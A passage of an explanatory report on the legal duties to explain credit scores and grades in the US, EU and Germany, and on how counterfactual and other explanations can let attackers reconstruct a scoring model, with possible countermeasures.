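| Refusal based at least partly on a credit report | Lender | Any numerical score the lender used, the range of possible scores, the key factors, the date and the score's source |
| Loan on materially worse terms than many other borrowers get, because of a credit report | Lender | A notice, with the same details if the lender used a score |
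| Application for a home mortgage | Lender | The score and the key factors |
| Consumer asks for a score | Credit bureau | A score and its key factors, usually for a fee |

A letter grade can count as a credit score under this Act, which defines one as "a numerical value or a categorization" that a statistical tool produces to predict credit behaviour such as default. The FHFA, which regulates housing finance, uses almost the same definition. A bill before the US House of Representatives in the 2019–2020 session would have kept the word "categorization" and extended the definition to anyone who grants credit.

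But in 2010, when Congress required lenders to disclose scores after refusing an applicant, it wrote "numerical credit score". A lender that used only a grade of D could argue that it has no numerical score to disclose. The applicant could reply that the same provision refers back to the definition of a credit score, which includes categories. A cautious lender would disclose the grade and the list of possible grades. On either reading, the lender discloses what it used, so it doesn't have to obtain an exact score it never saw.

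Numbering the grades from 1 to 5 would settle the argument, but an applicant told that she scored 2 on that scale would know no more than she did from the D. Asking the credit bureau may not help much either, because the Act lets bureaus supply a score from a model meant to help consumers understand their credit, which need not be the model the lender used.

The CFPB has recently cut back its rules and guidance, but lenders must still give reasons for refusing credit. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but guidance can only interpret this duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB then amended the regulation itself in April 2026, effective 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes. The rule stops treating a policy as discriminatory because of its unequal effects,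 narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the reasons a lender gives for a refusal. The National Consumer Law Center criticised the changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* still contained the regulation's sample refusal notices in August 2026.

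### When a score is already a decision

Under European law, what applicants are owed depends first on the decision rather than the score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, the person affected can demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, argued that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to it, because it only supplies a score and the bank decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The law firm Heuking (2026) explains that computing the score can itself be an automated decision if the score is decisive for what the lender does. According to the German consumer federation vzbv (2026), the applicant can then ask for a person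 to review the decision, state her own view and contest the outcome.

The court worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank that makes the decision usually can't explain the bureau's score, and the bureau, which could explain it, would have no duty to. A bank that receives only a grade knows even less. The ruling was about a probability value, but its reasoning depends on how heavily the lender relies on the value, not on its format. A lender that automatically refuses everyone with a D relies on the grade completely, so returning grades is unlikely to take a service outside the ruling.

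### Explaining without publishing the formula

The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She was puzzled because, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An applicant refused despite an A grade would have the same complaint, and adding more grades to the scale wouldn't resolve it.

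The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation has to enable her to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula doesn't achieve that, but explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result may be enough.

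For the applicant with 500 points, a counterfactual explanation could be "You use 50% of your card limit. At 33% you would have received a C." This is more useful than a reason code and doesn't disclose her exact score or any of the scorecard's weights. However, it does reveal that an otherwise identical applicant using 33% would sit almost exactly on a cut-off.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court didn't reject that interest, but it didn't let the firm decide for itself what to withhold. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), a firm that considers the requested information a trade secret must disclose it to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses how much the applicant may see. National law can't generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making*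 (2025) summarises the result as a duty to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

So a firm can probably keep the numbers in its scorecard (520, 1.2, 4 and 15) out of its letters to applicants, but it can't count on keeping them from a judge. Returning grades doesn't change this, because the applicant has a right to an explanation of how the firm used her data, and the firm used it to compute an exact score before assigning the grade.

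An exact score and a grade often exist side by side. In one Austrian case, a person had a rating of 2.02 and a "traffic-light" score of 2. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the country's federal administrative court, paused the case to wait for the ruling.

### How Germany applies the rulings

Four people sued SCHUFA to learn more about how it had calculated their scores. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent them their scores, rating grades and the types of data it used. A court in Dresden ordered it to explain more. ZDFheute's *BGH prüft Auskunftsanspruch* reports that the court thought people should be able to check whether a score is plausible and free of errors, but needn't be able to redo the mathematics.

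Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned those judgments on 21 October 2026 and sent the cases back. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil*, it held that a bureau doesn't owe an explanation for every score it computes. The applicant must prove that the score was decisive for something significant, such as a refused contract. But if SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company refused a contract soon afterwards, the court presumes that the score was the cause. Where the right to an explanation does apply, the court held that the 2023 letters weren't detailed enough, and the Dresden court must now decide how much detail is required.

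Martin Baumann, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, objects in Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa* that the right to information will erode if people must first show that a score harmed them. Harm may be hard to show for a person who got a D and a worse interest rate, or who never applied because she expected to be refused.

A change to German data protection law has since made this less of a problem. Since 20 November 2026, credit bureaus have had to disclose on request all the scores they calculated for a person in the past 12 months, the data they used, and the criteria that influenced the scores most, even if the person hasn't been refused anything. If a bureau uses grades to protect its model but calculates an exact score to assign each one, it probably has to disclose that score too. Four suitable applicants could then carry out the four-equation attack by comparing what the bureau sent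 them, even if no lender ever sees an exact score.

### New duties for lenders

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since the same day. When a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, she can ask for a person to step in, explain the assessment and its logic, and review the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her about this right. In Germany the new rules extend to loans under €200, which the research institute iff (2026) says is probably the most important change.

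These rights are against the lender, so they don't depend on showing that a bureau's score was decisive. That may matter more as lenders consider more than the score. Under the German law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), banks must base a credit check on relevant and accurate information about income, spending and other finances, and may lend only if repayment is likely. A bank can't satisfy this with a letter grade alone. But the more other information it considers, the weaker the applicant's claim that the grade decided her case, which also weakens her right to an explanation from the bureau. She would then have to rely on the bank's explanation, and the bank may not know why the bureau gave her a D.

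The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which will add duties such as documentation and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The owner of a simple scorecard might also dispute that it counts as AI.

### SCHUFA publishes its points

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a scorecard with twelve published criteria, and people can see their exact score as well as their class. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the maximum points for each criterion.

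| Criterion | Most points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | People with none |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past year | 117 | People with none |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past year | 99 | People with none or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more |
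| New instalment loans, past year | 66 | People with none |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | No loan or a short one |
| Mortgage | 55 | People who have one |
| Identity check | 38 | People who have passed one |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years or more, or no credit line |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | People who have repaid one properly |

The maximums add up to 999, the highest possible score. A score of 776 or more is "excellent", 709 or more "good", 642 or more "acceptable", and anything lower "sufficient". About 8% of people have unresolved payment problems and get no score.

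Someone with 705 points can see that she is four points short of "good". If she has never passed an identity check, she can also see that passing one would add 38 points. If she received only the class "acceptable", she would know neither. A small change in score can still move someone near a cut-off into a different class. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein* reports that the switch to the new formula moved about 8% of people down a class and 9% up, although nothing in their files had changed.

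SCHUFA presents its openness as voluntary. In Cash.Online's *Schufa stellt Bonitätssystem um*, Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia argues that more transparency became unavoidable after the two European rulings, because credit bureaus could no longer use trade secrecy as an excuse. She also thinks the published criteria are unfair to young people, who have short histories and move often, and to anyone who compares offers and changes provider. The points table supports her objection about moving. A person with 790 points who leaves an address after 20 years could lose as many as 94, which would take her from "excellent" past "good" to "acceptable" without a late payment. Critics can make the objection this exactly only because they can read the table.

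It is unclear how much of SCHUFA's scoring is open. *Neuer Schufa Score* reports that early on, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's old industry scores were receiving the new one. They have until the end of 2028 to switch. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA had been offering banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025, which consumers couldn't see in its app. Hampel and Heck, in *Was die Schufa lieber nicht erzählt*, point out that the press release for the new score opened with the words "one score".

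SCHUFA replied that it had never promised only one score. According to *Bericht*, it sends out the mortgage score about 300 times a week and the new score about 300,000 times. In dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, SCHUFA says it expects the new score to make up about 80% of its credit scores by the end of 2028, and promises to publish its criteria for the mortgage score once that score becomes relevant to consumers. The numbers support SCHUFA's point that lenders rarely use the hidden mortgage score, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out. A few large clients can also buy summaries of a person's debts and feed them into their own models, which SCHUFA can't explain.

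Publishing the formula seems to do SCHUFA little harm. Huertas notes in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people. A competitor that knows all twelve criteria still can't score anyone without knowing the age of their oldest bank contract or how many companies have enquired about them. But where a service's clients enter the applicants' details, they could use a published scorecard to calculate scores themselves and stop paying.

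## How explanations can reveal the model behind a grade

Lenders owe applicants reasons, and the most helpful reason is often a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with 50% utilisation, ten years of history and no missed payments learns, for example, that 33.3% utilisation would have earned her a C. An attacker who sees only grades needs about ten queries to find this point by bisection, but needs only one if the service also returns the explanation.

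### Four explanations instead of forty queries

Suppose the service publishes its cut-offs and explains each grade by stating the utilisation that would have earned the next one up. The attacker submits four invented applicants:

| Utilisation | Years | Missed payments | Grade | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | D | C at 33.3% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | E | D at 66.7% |
| 80% | 20 | 0 | D | C at 66.7% |
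| 50% | 10 | 1 | D | C at 20.8% |

Exact counterfactuals are boundary points, like the four that bisection finds in about forty queries, and the attacker works out the weights and the constant from them in the same way. A service that returns grades with exact counterfactuals is therefore as easy to copy as one that returns exact scores.

Explanations also weaken the protection that a credit bureau gets from scoring only real people, because a counterfactual shows any applicant where a cut-off lies. Four suitable borrowers could compare their letters and solve for the whole scorecard, unless the letters all concerned the same cut-off, in which case they could find only the relative weights.

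### The nearest point on a plane

How much one explanation reveals depends on what the service counts as the smallest change. Otto and colleagues worked this out for linear models with yes-or-no outputs, so their results apply to a graded scorecard one cut-off at a time.

Suppose the service measures straight-line distance after dividing each characteristic by its range, so that 100 percentage points of utilisation, 30 years of history and six missed payments each count as 1. The applicants who score exactly 520 form a plane, and the shortest path to a plane meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction depends only on the weights. For someone with 50% utilisation, ten years of history and one missed payment, the nearest point with a C is 38.6% utilisation, 13.4 years and 0.49 missed payments.

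This is absurd as advice but very informative to an attacker. Relative to their ranges, the three characteristics changed by −0.114, +0.114 and −0.085, a ratio of 4 to 4 to 3. The weights must have the same ratio, so one explanation reveals every relative weight and the position of the cut-off. A second explanation, about a different published cut-off, gives the scale.

Otto and colleagues prove that one exact counterfactual is enough under any differentiable distance. The points within a given distance of the applicant form a solid, and the counterfactual is where this solid, as the distance grows, first touches the plane. If the distance is differentiable, the solid has no corners, and only one plane can lie flat against its surface at a given point. If the service instead adds up the absolute changes, the solid has corners and usually touches the plane at one of them, where planes with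 many different tilts could also touch it.

Under the sum of absolute changes, at least one smallest change always affects only one characteristic, the one that gains the most points for its range. In this scorecard, utilisation and history tie at 1.2 points per hundredth of their ranges, while missed payments are worth 0.9. If the service chooses utilisation, the applicant with 500 points again gets the answer 33.3%. The attacker learns one point on the plane and that no other characteristic has a greater weight, but not the weights of the others. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 explanations are then enough to extract a model with p characteristics. The first explanation reveals which characteristic the answers change, and the attacker uses this to choose p more applicants whose answers are independent points on the plane.

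The table gives the number of answers needed to copy a scorecard with published cut-offs. If the explanations use the sum of absolute changes, the attacker can request the exploratory explanation for a different cut-off, so that explanation also gives the scale.

| What the service returns | Running scorecard | Model with 50 characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | about 40 | about 510 |
| Exact scores | 4 | 51 |
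| Grades and counterfactuals, sum of absolute changes | 4 | 51 |
| Grades and counterfactuals, straight-line distance | 2 | 2 |

These results assume that the service always finds the nearest counterfactual, that every characteristic can take any value, and that the advice may change all of them. Commercial scorecards break the second assumption by assigning points to ranges. If a scorecard deducts 36 points for utilisation from 20% to 39% and 60 points for utilisation from 40% to 59%, the service would advise the applicant with a D to get down to 39%. She would then have 524 points rather than exactly 520. The attacker learns only that she would score at least 520 at 39% and less than 520 at 40%, which gives a pair of inequalities instead of an equation.

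Sensible advice also breaks the third assumption. Nobody can gain three years of credit history in a month or undo a missed payment, so a service might let only utilisation change. Even with a straight-line distance, its answer would then be 33.3%, which wouldn't show how much history and missed payments affect the grade. If the advice could also change the number of recent card applications, one answer would reveal the relative weights of utilisation and card applications, but nothing about the other characteristics. Otto and colleagues' proofs don't cover fixed characteristics. An attacker who invents applicants can avoid this limit by varying history and missed payments between queries, as in the four-explanation attack, but someone asking about her own file can't.

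### Neural networks and trees

When there are no simple equations to solve, an attacker has to train a surrogate, and explanations help with that too. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, submitted ordinary records to small neural networks and trained surrogates on the records, the networks' answers and the counterfactuals. One network predicted which of 29,986 Taiwanese credit card users would default. The table shows the surrogates' fidelity.

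| What the network predicts | 100 queries with explanations | 1,000 queries with explanations | Answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 97% | 98% to 99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |
| Income over $50,000 | 89% | 94% to 95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending | 87% to 89% | 92% to 94% | 71% to 85% (1,192 queries) |

The comparison may exaggerate how much explanations help the attacker. Without them, copies of the reoffending model reached 71% fidelity when they used the original's design, but 85% when the attacker picked the best of five other designs. Part of the gap between copies made with and without explanations could therefore come from poor training. The attacker also had records similar to the training data. With randomly invented people, fidelity on the income model was only 84% to 86% after 1,000 queries.

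Even so, 100 queries is very few. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that an attacker can send them all in one batch and that they look like ordinary use. The PRADA detector would not have started testing by then.

A surrogate trained in this way tends to put the boundary in the wrong place. Given a D at 50% utilisation and a C at 33.3%, it will probably draw the line about halfway between them, near 41.7%. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) corrects this by submitting the counterfactual as a new query and asking what would reverse the result again. The service returns a D just above 33.3%, so the surrogate trains on two points just either side of the boundary. In tests on neural networks, including two trained on loan data, DualCF produced the most faithful copies when the attacker had few queries, but it needs two explanations for each starting applicant. A credit service could block it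 by explaining only how to reach a better grade, although an applicant with a C may reasonably want to know how close she is to losing it.

Khouna and colleagues use counterfactuals to make exact copies of decision trees. An example of such a tree is the invented one from earlier, which gives an E for two or more missed payments, an A for more than eight years of history, and a C otherwise.

1. The attacker submits the middle of every range: 50% utilisation, 15 years and three missed payments. The grade is an E, and the nearest applicant with a different grade has one missed payment. The tree must split between one and two.
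2. The attacker asks for a counterfactual among applicants with at least two missed payments. There is none, so they all get an E.
3. Among applicants with no more than one missed payment, the middle one gets an A. The nearest different grade is at eight years of history, which reveals another split.
4. The attacker checks both sides of that split. Neither contains a second grade, so everyone above eight years gets an A and everyone else a C.

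Five explanations reproduce all the grades, though banding still hides the tree's split on utilisation.

With this method, Khouna and colleagues recovered random forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly, using an average of 74 to 148 explanations. Some of those forests had over 9,000 nodes. But the data had only five characteristics, three of them yes-or-no, so there were few kinds of people to tell apart, and the trees largely repeated each other. The number of explanations needed in the worst case grows very quickly with the number of characteristics, from 241 for two characteristics with ten splits each to 322,101 for five. The theory extends to boosted trees, but the experiments covered only single trees and forests.

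The attack also needs a service that finds the nearest counterfactual within any limits the attacker sets. Magara and colleagues say that real services rarely offer this. An applicant who asks for advice that leaves her credit history unchanged sets one such limit, but the attack has to set limits on every characteristic at once.

### Weights, rankings and reason codes

Some explanations give a gradient instead of a cut-off, showing how much a small change in each characteristic would change the score. For a linear scorecard, the gradient is the list of weights (−1.2, 4 and −15), so one explanation reveals everything except the constant. A credit app that tells users that each percentage point of utilisation lowers their score by 1.2 points reveals one of these weights.

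Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, show that gradients quickly reveal neural networks too. According to *SoK*, their copy of a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels. A gradient contains a number for every pixel of the image, so it carries far more information than a label.

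Reason codes reveal much less, because they only rank characteristics. In the earlier example, people just above the pass mark averaged 30% utilisation and 12 years of history, and the applicant's high utilisation ranked above her short history. An attacker can search for the utilisation at which this order flips. It is 36.7% with ten years of history and 53.3% with five. Five years of history therefore offset 16.7 percentage points of utilisation, which gives the correct ratio of 3.33 points per year. But finding the two points takes two bisections, as many as working out the ratio from the grades themselves.

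Experiments also suggest that rankings add little. Magara and colleagues took the Autolycus attack, which alters the characteristics that an explanation ranks highest, and made it choose characteristics at random instead. They tested both versions on six tabular data sets, with five types of model for each. Using the ranking instead of random choices changed fidelity by an average of −0.16 percentage points with SHAP and −0.64 points with LIME, two common explanation methods. Both averages were within the margin of error. Individual results ranged from a loss of 15.4 points to a gain of 9.8, and the researchers found no rule for predicting which models a ranking helps to copy.

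LIME's explanations also include ranges of values, and the edges of these ranges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41. But an attacker can estimate the ranges from a few similar records, because by default their edges are just the quartiles of some background data. On the model that gained most, edges based on one record from each class raised fidelity by 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's own edges. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points on average, only when the attacker's data left out more than half of the classes.

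These attackers also saw probabilities, so a ranking could be more useful to someone who sees only grades. Magara and colleagues tested the ranking only as a way to choose which characteristic to alter next. Their results are good evidence that reason codes don't greatly help an attacker who already sees probabilities, but weaker evidence that the same is true of a credit service that returns only grades.

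The table compares what each kind of explanation would add to the D of the applicant with 500 points.

| Explanation | Example | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reason codes or a ranking | "High utilisation, then short history" | One inequality between two characteristics |
| Contributions in points | "Utilisation −24, history −8" | The weights, once a second applicant with different details gets an explanation |
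| Gradient | "Each percentage point of utilisation costs 1.2 points" | A weight |
| Counterfactual | "At 33% you would have received a C" | A point on a cut-off |

A counterfactual therefore costs the owner far more secrecy than reason codes.

### Keeping the advice useful

An owner can make counterfactuals less revealing by rounding them. To keep the advice true, the service has to round utilisation down and tell the applicant that 30% would be enough. On a $5,000 limit, she then pays off $1,000 instead of $850. An attacker who knows that the advice comes in steps of ten learns that the cut-off is between 30% and 40%, and needs seven more queries to find it to within a tenth of a percentage point. The total is eight queries, compared with ten without the advice, so rounded advice gives only a little help to an attacker who can invent applicants.

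It helps more with real files. If 30% earns a C and 40% doesn't, this applicant would score between 520 and 532 at 30%. That range is 12 points wide, compared with 40 for a grade alone. Telling her instead that the cut-off is somewhere between 30% and 40% would reveal the same information to an attacker and leave her less sure what to do.

*SoK* suggests limiting the precision, variety and amount of such advice, but doesn't test rounding. Rounding mainly hinders attackers who solve equations, and imprecision doesn't always hinder those who train surrogates. In most of Khouna and colleagues' experiments, surrogates trained on approximate counterfactuals were more faithful than those trained on exact ones, probably because the approximate counterfactuals were more varied.

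Robust counterfactuals include a safety margin, so that the applicant still gets her C if her card balance rises slightly. Otto and colleagues find that, when distance is measured as the sum of absolute changes, robust counterfactuals double the number of queries an attacker needs, to p + 1 explanations and p + 1 ordinary queries. The ordinary queries show which side of the cut-off each applicant started on. But a credit service returns the grade along with the explanation, so the attacker can learn this without separate queries.

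Robust advice is worth giving for the applicant's sake, but its margin barely protects the scorecard. Suppose the service always aims for four points above the cut-off and advises the applicant to reach 30%. Every apparent cut-off shifts by the same four points, so the four-explanation attack still finds the correct weights. Only the constant is wrong, at 516 instead of 520, and one bisection corrects it.

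Random changes to the advice can hide more of the model. *SoK* reports that neural networks were almost as hard to copy when counterfactuals were generated with differential privacy as when there were no explanations, and the advice kept some of its usefulness. In lending, though, two applicants with identical files could get different advice.

*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes marking the explanations instead of degrading them, so the owner can later recognise a model trained on them. This might deter a competitor who sells a rival score. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that watermarks don't help against someone who keeps the copy in-house, such as a client who wants to stop paying fees. A scorecard with four numbers also leaves little room for a hidden mark.

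The owner can keep the advice exact by restricting who receives it. The service could send lenders the grade and reason codes, and show the counterfactual, computed from the applicant's real file, only to the applicant after checking her identity. An attacker could then no longer choose the inputs and would have to collect advice letters from other people. Extracting a scorecard with 49 unknown numbers would take at least 49 letters, and probably many more, since advice based on ranges gives inequalities rather than equations. A broker with hundreds of clients might still collect enough. The protection is also weaker where the lender has to explain the decision, because the lender then needs to see the counterfactual.

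Restricting access to explanations protects the applicant as well as the model's owner. *SoK* recommends treating stored explanations as sensitive data, because the person who reads one may not be the person it describes. Suppose a landlord who knows the scorecard finds a letter advising the applicant to cut her utilisation by 17 percentage points, the smallest whole number that would earn her a C. He can tell that her score is between 499.6 and 500.8. If he also knows that she has ten years of history and no missed payments, he can work out that she uses 50% of her card limit, which he could not have done from her D alone.
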